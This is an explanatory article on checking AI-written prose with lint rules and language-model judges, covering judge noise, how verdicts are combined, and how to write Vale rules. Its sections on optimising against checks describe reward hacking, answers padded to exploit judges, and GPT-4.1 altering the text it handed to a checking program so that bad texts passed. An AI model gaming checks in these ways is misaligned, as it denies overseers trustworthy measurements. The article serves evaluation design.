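# Lint rules and model-graded checks for AI-generated text, and what changes when the author optimises against them

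## What linters and model-graded checks are, and what it means to optimise against them

A linter is a program that compares a file with a list of fixed rules and reports each place where the file breaks one. In a model-graded check, a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, assesses whether the text meets a requirement written in ordinary words. Teams that check AI-generated text often use both. They use code to check things that can be counted or matched, such as a word limit or a banned phrase, and a model to check things that require reading the text, such as whether an email answers the question it replies to.

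The author is the system that produces the text, usually a language model, and the judge is the model that checks it. Either layer can pass text that breaks the requirement (a false pass) or reject text that meets it (a false alarm).

### From lint to prose linters

The word "linter" comes from lint, a Bell Laboratories command described in Johnson's *Lint, a C Program Checker* (1978). Lint examined programs in the C language for bugs and for constructions that were legal but wasteful or error-prone. Compilers, which turn source code into programs that run, did little of this checking because they had to be fast. In one of Johnson's examples, a programmer tests whether an unsigned variable, which cannot hold a negative number, is below zero. The code is legal C, but the test can never succeed, so lint prints the message "degenerate unsigned comparison".

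Johnson acknowledged that no algorithm can determine in general whether a program ever calls a given function, since that may depend on the program's input. Lint therefore used an easier test, counting a function as used only if the code mentioned it. This rule detects a sign of the fault rather than the fault itself, so it can miss a function that is mentioned but never called. Johnson also warned that if too few messages point to real bugs, they "lose their credibility" and obscure the important ones.

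Pacer and Suchow (2016), in *Linting science prose and the science of prose linting*, applied the idea to English with a tool called Proselint, whose rules come from usage guides. One rule concerns the word "decimate", which originally meant killing one in ten and now usually means destroying a large part. Some readers object whichever way a writer uses it, so the rule bans it. The whole test is a regular expression, a notation for text patterns:

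`decimat(?:e|es|ed|ing)?`

For a file called text.md that opens with "Fires can decimate a forest", Proselint would report a match at `text.md:0:10` (line 0, character 10, counting from zero), with the name of the rule and advice to find another word. The rule checks only the letters, so it also matches a historian's account of Roman officers decimating a legion, where the word has its original sense.

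Other lint rules count how often something appears. *Linting Style and Substance in READMEs* (Mynampaty, Josephine and colleagues, 2026) presents LintMe, a linter for READMEs, the introductory files of software projects. Its emoji rule counts emoji and checks that there are fewer than 20 in the document, fewer than 4 in a paragraph and fewer than 2 on a line. Many other prose linters exist, including Vale, and some now target AI-generated text in particular. *LLM cliché highlighter* (Willison, 2026) presents a small pattern-matching tool for phrases that language models overuse. In the sentence "That loss is real and it's worth naming", one of its patterns matches "is real and" and another matches "worth naming".

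### Language models as judges

A README without emoji or clichés can still read like an advertisement. LintMe also has a rule that requires a neutral tone. No pattern defines neutral tone, so LintMe asks a language model whether the text is neutral.

A criterion is a single requirement that a judge checks, and a rubric is the weighted list of criteria for a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, includes the criterion "Resolution was clearly explained" for a customer-support system that handles refunds. The judge receives the conversation and the criterion, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. A linter could check that the word "refund" appears, but not that a customer would understand what happens next, because there are too many ways to explain this well or badly.

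*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". The researchers wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no reference answer and for which older metrics based on word overlap work badly. Human ratings worked but were slow and expensive, so they had GPT-4, then among the strongest models, do the rating and compared its choices with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from members of the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Some of the judges picked the better of two answers, while others scored a single answer, with or without a reference solution. Checking one draft against a written criterion derives from the single-answer form.

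### One draft through both layers

The Python package *linnl* is a small working example of a two-layer stack that checks text for signs of language-model prose. Some of its rules run in code, and most go to a judge, which can be Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Rule CHR004 flags semicolons. Under rule ZIN002, "Brevity", the judge looks for "words that do no work", such as padding and throat-clearing openers. Users can add their own rules by writing a regular expression for the code layer or a sentence of plain English for the judge.

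Suppose a draft called notes.md contains the line "No config. No cron. No surprises." and later "Set it up once; forget about it." The user types `linnl lint notes.md`. The code layer scans the characters and finds the semicolon. The judge checks the text against its rule descriptions and flags the "No config" line under rule SCH003, with the explanation that three fragments in a row open with the same word for emphasis. linnl then prints one list with the line numbers, the quoted text and a total of two violations in one file. The team decides how to use the list. Anthropic describes requiring every check to pass, requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mixing the two.

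Many pipelines return the results of these checks to the author, so the checks shape the text as well as measure it. The blog post *The Linter That Knows What It Can't Catch* (2026) describes a system that writes advertising copy for a drinkware brand. A linter checks each draft, a language-model critic reviews it, and a model then rewrites it, for up to three rounds. linnl can also run inside Claude Code or Codex, where the model that wrote a draft can read the problems linnl flags and revise.

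### What each layer offers

A lint rule costs practically nothing to run. Providers of judge models charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judge models, from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens. At those prices, reading 2,000 tokens (roughly a 1,000-word draft with its instructions) costs between three hundredths of a cent and one cent. At the highest price, a training run that grades a million drafts costs $10,000 for each criterion that gets its own call. This gives developers a reason to use a cheaper judge in training, where the author optimises against it hardest. Lint rules are also faster than judges. The drinkware linter takes milliseconds, while its critic takes seconds.

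A lint rule also gives the same verdict on the same text every time, but a judge may not. The usual remedy is to fix the model version and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, took both precautions and ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs. On one benchmark of paired answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 40% on the items where its verdicts changed at all.

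Most of this noise averaged out when Ayyagari used Gemini's verdicts to rank ten models, and the sets of top-ranked models were the same in all ten runs. A team deciding whether to publish a single draft has no such average to rely on, and drafts near the pass mark are the most likely to get a different verdict on a second try.

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. The "decimate" rule gives the same wrong result about the Roman legion every time it runs. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, but both had a position bias above 0.10, meaning that the answer labelled A won more than 60% or less than 40% of the time. Because the order of the answers was swapped, it should have won half the time.

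Auditability means being able to find out why a check gave its verdict and to change the check if the reason is bad. Mynampaty and colleagues use an earlier scheme, the "linting ladder", which covers whether a tool can test a rule automatically, let users adjust it, point to the cause of a failure and offer a fix. A regular expression is easy to audit because anyone can read the rule and see which characters matched. A model judge can quote a passage and give a reason, but nobody can trace that reason back to a line of code. Giving the judge one criterion at a time makes its verdicts somewhat easier to audit, since a team can see which requirement failed and reword it. It may also catch more problems. LintMe flagged an average of 25.4 issues per README, against 7.25 when Mynampaty and colleagues gave language models all the rules in one prompt. However, they had no agreed set of correct answers,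 so some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

The judge's main advantage is that it can catch problems that code rules miss. Pacer and Suchow rank usage errors by how hard they are to detect, from those that simple word replacements and regular expressions can catch to those that need human-level understanding. Their example of the hardest kind is "John hit Peter in his only nose", where "only" may be misplaced, or the writer may mean that Peter, unusually, has just one nose. Their own tool started with the easy errors. The drinkware blog gives a more ordinary case, a slogan beginning "Engineered for people who refuse to settle", which passes every code rule in the pipeline but could describe any product from any brand. Based on that one pipeline, the blogger guesses that a linter can catch about 60% of the obvious AI patterns in first drafts, a critic can flag another 15 to 20%, and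 the rest get past both.

### When the author writes to pass

The error rates people quote for checks tend to come from text that was not written to pass them. Pacer and Suchow, for example, looked for false alarms in essays from magazines such as *Harper's*, *The New Yorker* and *The Atlantic*. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's judgements of chatbot answers to users' questions.

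Zheng and colleagues also tested text built to exploit a judge. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and pasted the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. All three judges declared a tie when given two identical answers, so testing them only on identical answers would have missed the weakness. Judges have improved since then. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between extra length and a favourable verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 models. But they used ordinary answers, so their result doesn't show how the same judges would treat answers padded on purpose.

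A set of checks produces a proxy score, a number that stands in for the quality people want, which is harder to measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call that quality the gold reward and assume a developer never observes it directly. A draft's proxy score might be the share of criteria it passes, and its gold reward would be how well it serves its readers.

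Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. For example, sentence length is a rough guide to readability until the author learns to meet the limit by chopping sentences in half. The result is reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or gets worse. Selecting text by its score can produce this even when the author doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

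Best-of-n selection can let more bad text through even when the checks remain just as accurate on each draft. The author writes n drafts, the checks score all of them, and only the top-scoring draft goes forward. Suppose all the drafts are bad and each has an independent 1% chance of falsely passing. With one draft, the chance that a bad text gets through is 1%. With 50 drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and the system then selects a draft that passed.

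In reinforcement learning (RL), the author model writes drafts, the checks score them, and training adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A shortcut that turned up in one draft out of a hundred can become the model's normal way of writing. Prompting the model with the rules and letting it revise also optimise the text against the checks, without any training.

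*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured the effect under controlled conditions. The researchers trained a proxy model on the preferences of a fixed "gold" model, which stood in for human raters, and then optimised against the proxy while tracking the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the author's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. The proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under RL and best-of-n.

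According to Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once data is the limit, more optimisation brings no gain and risks doing harm. More data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the data-limited gain by a factor of about 1.4.

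Both studies optimised against learned models that output a single number. A stack of lint rules and written criteria could be easier or harder to exploit. An author can satisfy some lint rules exactly by never using the banned pattern, which leaves the judge as the only obstacle. But the rules and the judge check different things, so a trick that works on one may not work on the other. The accuracy of an error rate measured on ordinary text, when applied to text produced to pass such a stack, depends on which effect is larger and how strongly the author optimises.

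## Dividing requirements between code and model, and combining the verdicts

A team that uses both lint rules and a model grader has to decide which should check each requirement, and what to do with a draft that passes some checks and fails others. Suppose a software company uses a language model to write its help pages. One page, written from an engineer's notes, explains how to restore a deleted file with the company's backup program. The page has to meet the ten requirements in a style sheet.

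| No. | Requirement | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The page has at most 600 words. | Code | A program counts words exactly. |
| 2 | It has exactly one top-level heading. | Code | The file marks each heading with a symbol. |
| 3 | It contains no phrase from the banned list, such as "seamless". | Code | The list is fixed, so a text search is enough. |
| 4 | Every link leads to a page that exists. | Code | A program can open each link. |
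| 5 | Every numbered step starts with a verb. | Both | Code finds the steps, but some first words can be a noun or a verb. |
| 6 | The oldest supported version given on the page matches the release record. | Both | A model finds the version in the prose and code compares it. |
| 7 | The engineer's notes support every claim. | Model | Two sentences can agree without sharing any words. |
| 8 | The page has no padding. | Model | Whether a sentence is padding depends on what the reader needs. |
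| 9 | Each warning comes before the step it concerns. | Model | Someone has to understand the warning to know which step that is. |
| 10 | "Not X but Y" contrasts appear only where they correct a likely mistake. | Both | Code finds the contrasts and a model decides whether each one is useful. |

### Hard and soft constraints

Requirements 1 to 4 are what *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls hard constraints. They concern the surface of a text, such as its length or format, and a program can check them objectively. Requirements 7 to 9 are soft constraints, which concern meaning or style. The labels don't indicate importance. An invented menu option breaks a soft constraint, but it could make a reader lose their file. That is more serious than breaking a hard constraint with a second top-level heading, which mostly looks untidy.

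*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from largely the same group, gives a prompt that has a language model sort constraints by whether simple lexical rules are enough to check them.

A team with only ten requirements can sort them by hand, which is safer than having a model do it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which constraints in an instruction code can check, then writes the code. With a small model, GPT-4o-mini, the system mis-sorted constraints in 508 of 820 instructions. For example, it sometimes used code to check a text's topic, by searching for the word "education". Its F1 score, which combines the share of passed texts that were good with the share of good texts that passed, was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% when the same model judged each text as a whole.

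Rewording a requirement can move it between the model and the code. A model has to judge whether a page meets "Keep the page short", but code can check "at most 600 words" by counting. The word limit takes less compute to check and gives repeatable results, but it is a different requirement, since 590 words can be far too many for a task with three steps. The style sheet therefore keeps requirement 8, on padding, alongside the word limit.

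### How much the split helps

VerIF, the method in the second Peng paper, checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with a judge. In a pilot, the researchers compared this with using only code or only the judge. They used 444 pairs of responses from *Agentic Reward Modeling*. In each pair, one response met every constraint in its instruction and the other broke at least one, and each method had to pick the response that met them all.

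| Method | Bad response broke only hard constraints | Bad response broke only soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Judge only (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and judge (QwQ-32B) | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Many of these figures are below the 50% that random guessing would achieve, probably because of ties. A method that gives both responses the same score has not picked the better one. Code that checks only length, format and keywords would nearly always give the same score to two responses that differ only in tone.

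The judges did worst on length and keywords, which Peng and colleagues attributed to language models' difficulty with counting. Su and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4.1, which tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. Newer judges may count better than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, but a word count in code would still be exact.

Su and colleagues' results also separate the effect of splitting up the requirements from the effect of using code. Their benchmark has 391 texts that follow their instructions and 429 that do not. GPT-4.1 passed 347 of the 429 bad texts when it judged each text as a whole. When the system listed the constraints and had GPT-4.1 judge them one at a time, 81 bad texts passed. When code checked the hard constraints, 23 passed. False alarms, where a good text is rejected, rose from 2 to 49 with splitting alone, then fell to 18 with code. Tuning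 the whole-text judge's prompt cut false passes to 41 but raised false alarms to 173.

Peng and colleagues then used VerIF as the reward in reinforcement learning. They built about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, 77.7% of them soft. For each response, code gave a 1 if all the hard constraints held and a 0 otherwise, the judge did the same for the soft constraints, and the reward was the average of the two. One of the two models they trained, TULU 3 SFT, rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check. It scored higher than the finished TULU 3 (79.7%), which was trained from the same starting point with far more data. The researchers also used IFEval to choose which version of the model to keep, which inflates that score a little. But the model improved on other benchmarks too, and its mathematics and general knowledge did not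 get worse.

They also trained the same model with parts of the check missing. CFBench, in the last column, covers a wider range of constraints, including soft ones.

| Checks used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Judge for everything | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Judge for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2% | 73.0% |
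| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Training on code verdicts alone gave the lowest IFEval score of the four, even though code can check everything in IFEval, and it left the model worse on CFBench than before training. Using the judge for everything lowered IFEval by only 2.8 points, much less than expected from the judge's 31.5% in the pilot. The quality of the judge mattered more. IFEval fell to 76.9% when Qwen2.5-72B replaced QwQ-32B as the judge, with code still checking the hard constraints. Other training systems, including IFDecorator and PROCTOR, also combine code and model verdicts.

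### Requirements that need both layers

Requirement 6 concerns a version number that could appear anywhere in the page, perhaps next to other version numbers. A model can find the right one, and code can compare it with the release record. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade answers to questions about images this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They hide the correct value from the extracting model so that it cannot copy the value instead of reading the answer. When they revealed the value, the false-pass rate on answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 11.5% to 15.7%. When they dropped the code comparison and let the model decide, the rate was 15.1%. Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed at about 95% in all three setups, so testing only on them would have missed both problems.

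The model should return a value, such as "4.2", rather than a verdict. If it returns "the version is correct: true" and code only confirms that the word is "true", the model has made the whole decision. The model also should not supply the text that code checks. In all 23 cases where Su and colleagues' full system accepted a bad text, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the checking program, and the altered version met the instruction. The program should read the draft directly from the file.

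For requirement 5, code can find the numbered steps and accept those that start with an unambiguous verb, such as "Choose". It sends the rest to the judge, because a word such as "Record" can be a verb ("Record the file name") or a noun ("Record names appear on the left").

Requirement 10 is harder because the same rhetorical pattern can be a fault in one sentence and right in another. "Restoring a file isn't a chore, it's peace of mind" is empty, but "Restoring a file doesn't overwrite the current version, it creates a copy" corrects a mistake that might stop a nervous reader from going ahead. A regular expression matches both. So code can flag the passages, and the judge then only has to decide whether each contrast corrects something the reader is likely to believe.

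*platitude*, a Python package that looks for signs of AI writing, uses lint rules that deliberately flag too much, then has a model answer a closed question about each flagged passage. The developer tested it on 41 good texts that contained a suspect pattern. The model wrongly flagged 6 of them (14.6%) when it answered closed questions and 13 (31.7%) when it reviewed the texts with no fixed question. One person labelled all the texts, so the figures reflect one reader's taste.

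The developer's taste later changed, and in August 2026 they made the "not X but Y" rule unconditional because even contrasts with real content kept reading badly. The new rule flags 56 of the 139 texts the developer had originally labelled clean. An unconditional ban is simple and free to run, and a team that dislikes the pattern enough may accept the extra rejections. It would be a poor choice for the backup page, where a contrast may be the clearest way to prevent a mistake.

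Nomination only works if the patterns are loose, because the judge never checks a passage that the code misses. An unnecessary nomination just adds one call to the judge.

### Average, weighted sum, all-must-pass and veto

Suppose the author produces two versions of the backup page. Version A describes a menu option that doesn't exist, so it fails only requirement 7. Version B has one padded sentence, so it fails only requirement 8. Whether each version passes depends on how the team combines the ten verdicts. Where this table shows a score, the page needs at least 0.8 to pass.

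| Way of combining | Version A (invented option) | Version B (one padded sentence) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.90, passes | 0.90, passes |
| Weighted sum, requirement 7 counting five times | 0.64, fails | 0.93, passes |
| All must pass | Fails | Fails |
| Veto for requirements 1 to 4, average of the other six | 0.83, passes | 0.83, passes |
| Veto for requirements 1 to 4 and 7, average of the other five | Fails | 0.80, passes |

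Averaging all the verdicts gives an invented menu option the same weight as a wrong page length. Averaging by layer, as VerIF does, has a similar weakness. If a page meets every hard constraint but invents a menu option, code gives 1, the judge gives 0 and the page scores 0.5. A well-supported page that misses the length requirement at 700 words also scores 0.5. In training, a draft that scores 0.5 still beats one that scores 0, so the author can learn to satisfy the code rules first and leave the claims unsupported. Multiplying the two scores, which VerIF mentions but does not do, would give both pages 0.

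A weighted sum can treat some faults as worse than others. With equal weights, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria give credit for the same property twice (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026). If the style sheet also asked for "concise sentences" and "no throat-clearing", padding would count about three times.

Weights can make only a limited number of requirements mandatory. Failing a single requirement makes a page fail overall only if that requirement's share of the total weight is greater than 1 minus the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.8, the share has to exceed 20%, so at most four requirements can carry enough weight.

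Studies differ on how much the combining rule matters, perhaps because they tested different things. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only the weighting and grouping, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, and found no consistent improvement in the evaluations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria that were never used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Under a sum, a reminder to stay hydrated could add as much to the score as the right decision about how urgently a patient needed care.

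Changing the weights did not help. Sorting the same criteria into a few groups, and counting a group only if every criterion in it was met, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. A language model, not a physician, applied those criteria, and regrouping alone helped much less on science questions. Still, the result suggests that a team whose author trains on the score should be more careful about summing criteria than a team that only ranks finished texts. For the backup page, requirements 5, 6 and 9 could form one group about whether a reader can follow the instructions.

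**Requiring every check to pass** removes the trade-offs between them, and it can work well in training. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for following complex instructions. The trained model scored 58.1 with an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with a mix of the two.

Requiring a draft to pass every check makes success rare in training. If a draft has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the ten requirements, it meets all of them only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. The RL method in several of these studies compares a handful of drafts written for the same task and learns from the differences in their scores. With eight drafts, all of them fail about 40% of the time, and the author learns nothing from that task. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), which defines its score as the product of the individual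 verdicts, acknowledges this problem but points out that every failure can still be traced to a named criterion. This is a reason to store all ten verdicts even when only the combined verdict counts.

False alarms are the bigger problem for a team that publishes or rejects finished pages. If each of ten independent checks wrongly rejects 4% of good pages, a good page passes all ten with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so the checks together reject about 34% of good pages. Keeping that total at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check.

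These figures are a worst case for the style sheet. Requirements 1 and 2 should produce almost no false alarms, and if only six of the ten checks err at 4%, the total false-alarm rate is about 22%. The rate is also lower when checks tend to err on the same pages, and it would stay at 4% if all ten wrongly rejected the same ones.

Requiring every check to pass reduces false passes mainly for pages with several faults. If each check misses 20% of the faults it is meant to catch, a page with one fault has a 20% chance of passing. A page with two faults, each covered by a different check, has a 4% chance, assuming the misses are independent.

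A veto lets some checks reject a page outright while the rest contribute to a score. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends giving the code check a veto when a model trains on both the code check and the judge, so that a zero from the code check also sets the judge's score to zero. Otherwise a broken output can still earn partial credit. If the judge gives it 0.4 for effort and the judge's score has half the weight, the output earns 0.2.

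A veto by code alone won't stop version A, because no code rule checks for invented menu options. Yu and colleagues veto any text that fails an essential criterion, whether code or a model checks it, so extra merits count only once the text meets the essential criteria. They also use code-style vetoes for faults such as endless repetition.

A check needs a low false-alarm rate before it gets a veto. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) found that its judge's penalty criteria, which look for specific mistakes in scientific answers, flagged 39% of clean answers. The paper kept those criteria out of the veto and gave them small weights in the score. For the backup page, requirements 1, 2 and 4 can have a veto from the start. Requirement 7 should get one because invented instructions do real harm, but only after the team has measured how often the judge wrongly calls a claim unsupported. Until then,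 a failure there can send the page to a person. Requirements 8 and 10 belong in the score or in a list of suggested edits.

### Running the cheap checks first

Lint rules usually run first and the judge second, as in the drinkware pipeline. The saving depends on how many drafts the lint rules stop. For illustration, suppose the company generates 10,000 drafts, lint rules cost nothing, and judging a draft takes six calls at half a cent each, or 3 cents in total.

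- If the judge reads every draft, the bill is $300.
- If the lint rules run first and reject 40% of drafts, the judge reads 6,000 and the bill is $180.

In general, the cost per draft is the lint cost plus (1 − r) times the judge cost, where r is the share of drafts that the lint rules reject.

The company may prefer to repair the rejected drafts instead of discarding them. If one repair is enough for each, all 10,000 drafts eventually reach the judge and the cost is $300 again. Running both layers on every draft would cost $420, because the judge would grade 4,000 drafts both before and after repair.

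The same idea applies to the order of the judge's calls. If the team stops at the first failure and the failures are independent, the cheapest order starts with the check that has the lowest cost per rejection. Suppose the padding check costs 0.5 cents and rejects 10% of drafts, while the claims check costs 2 cents and rejects 20%. Running the padding check first costs an average of 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 cents per draft, compared with 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 cents if the claims check runs first.

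How a team combines the verdicts determines whether it can skip the judge when a lint rule fails. Under a veto or all-must-pass rule it can, because the failed lint rule already rejects the draft. If the training reward is an average of the two scores, the judge has to score every draft. This was slow for Peng and colleagues, who ran QwQ-32B as the judge on eight high-end graphics processors. Scoring a batch took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of each training step. They also trained a much smaller judge on QwQ-32B's verdicts. It took about 120 seconds on one processor, but the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval instead of 84.5%.

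Stopping early also means that the author learns about fewer faults at once, which matters if it is going to revise. Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 correct nine failed texts. It fixed all nine in fewer than five rounds when it was told which constraints were broken, but three were still wrong after 15 rounds when it was told only that the text had failed. Nine texts are too few for a firm conclusion, but where each round of revision is slow or costly, it may be worth running every check and returning the full list.

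A lint rule that discards drafts before the judge reads them also has to avoid rejecting good pages, because no later check can restore them. If 3% of good help pages quote an error message that contains a banned phrase, requirement 3 would discard that entire 3%.

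## Writing lint rules for prose and measuring their false alarms

To avoid discarding good drafts, a team needs to know how often each lint rule fires on good writing. This rate depends partly on the kind of rule.

### From fixed phrases to repeated openings

The simplest rule bans an exact word or phrase. Tramel's *Slop Guard*, a linter for AI-assisted writing, lists about 80 words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "seamless", and about 50 stock phrases, such as "it's worth noting".

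A regular expression can match phrases whose words vary. Willison had a language model build the cliché highlighter after reading too many articles full of lines like "no fluff, no filler, no jargon". The pattern `no \w+, no \w+`, in which `\w+` stands for any word, catches such lines without a list of every variation. It also raises a false alarm on "no fever, no cough" in a doctor's notes.

Other rules count how often something appears. With Vale's *occurrence* check, a team can limit a sentence to three commas or require at least one link in a paragraph. A rate rule divides the count by the length of the text. Slop Guard, for example, flags more than one em dash per 150 words. Rates make long and short texts comparable, but they work badly on very short ones. A single em dash puts a 100-word email over Slop Guard's limit.

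Structural rules check the shape of a text. Slop Guard flags six or more bullet points in a row. It also flags a text of five or more sentences if the standard deviation of the sentence lengths is less than 0.3 times their average. If the average sentence has 15 words, the standard deviation must be at least 4.5 words. A good page of short instructions could easily break this rule.

Some faults only appear across several texts. One email that opens with "Thanks for reaching out" is fine, but fifty of them read like a form letter. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, had language models write the same task up to ten times and compared the first five words of each result. Their score for repeated openers is

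T = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of samples and p is the share that begin with the most common opener, averaged over tasks. The formula subtracts 1/N because even ten different openers give a share of one in ten. If four of ten samples start the same way, the score is 100 × (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 33.

Mistral Large scored 91.2, meaning that on average about 92% of its samples for a task began with the same five words. The lowest score, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 24.8, corresponds to about 32%. In most of the email tasks, the repeated opener included a greeting to the named recipient, which a good email should have. Removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by 1.2 to 8.7 points but hardly changed the models' ranking.

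### Writing a rule in Vale

The style sheet for the backup company's help pages bans "seamless". In Vale, that rule is a short file:

```yaml
extends: existence
message: "'%s' is on the banned list. Name the benefit or cut it."
level: error
ignorecase: true
tokens:
  - 'seamless(?:ly)?'
```

The first line sets the type of check, here one that reports any matching text. Vale replaces `%s` in the message with the matched word. It matches whole words by default, so the pattern needs the optional "ly" to catch "seamlessly".

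Vale's *Styles* lists suggestion, warning and error as the three levels a rule can have. Only an error makes the run fail. The software company GitLab uses all three levels, according to its *Vale documentation tests*. Errors cover branding, trademarks and anything that breaks the display of a page, and they stop the automated build. Warnings cover general style and appear next to the changed lines during review. Suggestions appear only in the writer's own editor.

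Vale also reads a file's markup, the symbols that mark headings, links and code, and by default it applies rules only to the prose. This prevents a false alarm when a help page quotes an error message containing a banned phrase, as long as the page formats the message as code. A rule that needs to inspect the markup can use the `raw` scope, but Vale's *FAQ* warns that such a rule also fires inside code samples and that writers can't switch it off with a comment in the text.

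To allow an exception, a team can use comments to turn off a rule for one passage, add a phrase to one rule's list of exceptions, or add a word to the project's vocabulary, which exempts it from every rule. The vocabulary suits product names but is easy to misuse. If a company that bans "seamless" added the word to the vocabulary to silence alerts about a product called Seamless Restore, the ban would stop working throughout the project. GitLab asks writers to turn off only the rule that causes the problem, and only for the lines affected.

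### Returning alerts to the model

Kato's *Introducing Voices* presents a package of Vale rules for AI-written text, which can run through a plugin for Claude Code. Whenever Claude writes a prose file, the plugin runs Vale and gives Claude the alerts in the same turn, before the user sees the text.

In one of Kato's examples, Claude drafted a changelog entry for a release with a new cache and 40% faster cold starts, using the phrases "excited to share", "leverages" and "not just faster". Vale returned four alerts, each with a line number and advice, along with an instruction to fix them without disabling any rule. Claude cut the entry to two plain sentences that passed. The new version reads much better, but it adds a claim that builds are faster "across the board", and no rule in the package can check whether that is true.

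Repairs can also introduce new violations. Kato had Claude explain how computers find websites using only the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary from 1930. Claude had the full list in its prompt but still broke the rule 25 times in 118 words. Four rounds of repair brought the count to 2, 1, 1 and then 0, and the fixes themselves introduced words outside the list, such as "network" and "distant", so the linter has to run again after every repair.

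By default, the plugin returns only errors, so a rule's level also determines whether it affects what the author writes. Teams should check that their error-level rules don't conflict. One style in Kato's *Voices* package requires a line beginning "Next:", but a shared rule forbids that use of a colon, so users have to turn the shared rule off.

### Setting a limit from human writing

Some phrases are a fault only when they appear too often. Suppose the backup company wants to limit "note that". It collects 400 help pages that people wrote and editors approved, averaging 500 words each. The phrase appears 120 times in these 200,000 words, or 0.6 times per 1,000 words.

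A limit of three times the human rate, or 1.8 uses per 1,000 words, would flag every 500-word page that used the phrase even once, because a single use is already 2 per 1,000. It is better to count how many human-written pages each possible limit would flag.

| Flag a page with | Human pages flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more uses | 88 of 400 | 22% |
| 2 or more uses | 26 of 400 | 6.5% |
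| 3 or more uses | 6 of 400 | 1.5% |

The average alone would have underestimated how many pages have three or more uses. If the 120 uses were scattered at random, only one or two pages would have that many. Six do, because a writer who uses a phrase once is more likely to use it again.

Flagging three or more uses looks reasonable, although six pages are a small sample and the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.7% to 3.2%. Even the low end is above 0.5%, which is roughly the limit for each check when a page has to pass ten of them, so this rule should start as a warning. The company should also run it on the author's drafts. The rule is useful if 20% of them have three or more uses, but if only 1% do, the author overuses the phrase no more than people do.

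The human texts need to be of the same kind as the texts being checked. Roongta and colleagues compared model-written text with old emails from the company Enron, blog posts, tweets and messages from the chat service Discord. People used at most 0.041 em dashes per 1,000 words in the four collections, and none at all in the emails and tweets. The models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5. The lowest rate for any model in any genre was twelve times the highest human rate.

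Roongta and colleagues warn that the gap in em dash use, which looks like a near-perfect sign of AI writing, may partly reflect typing habits and the age of the texts. Slop Guard's limit of one em dash per 150 words is about 160 times the highest rate in those collections. A company whose human writers use em dashes freely would have to set its own limit.

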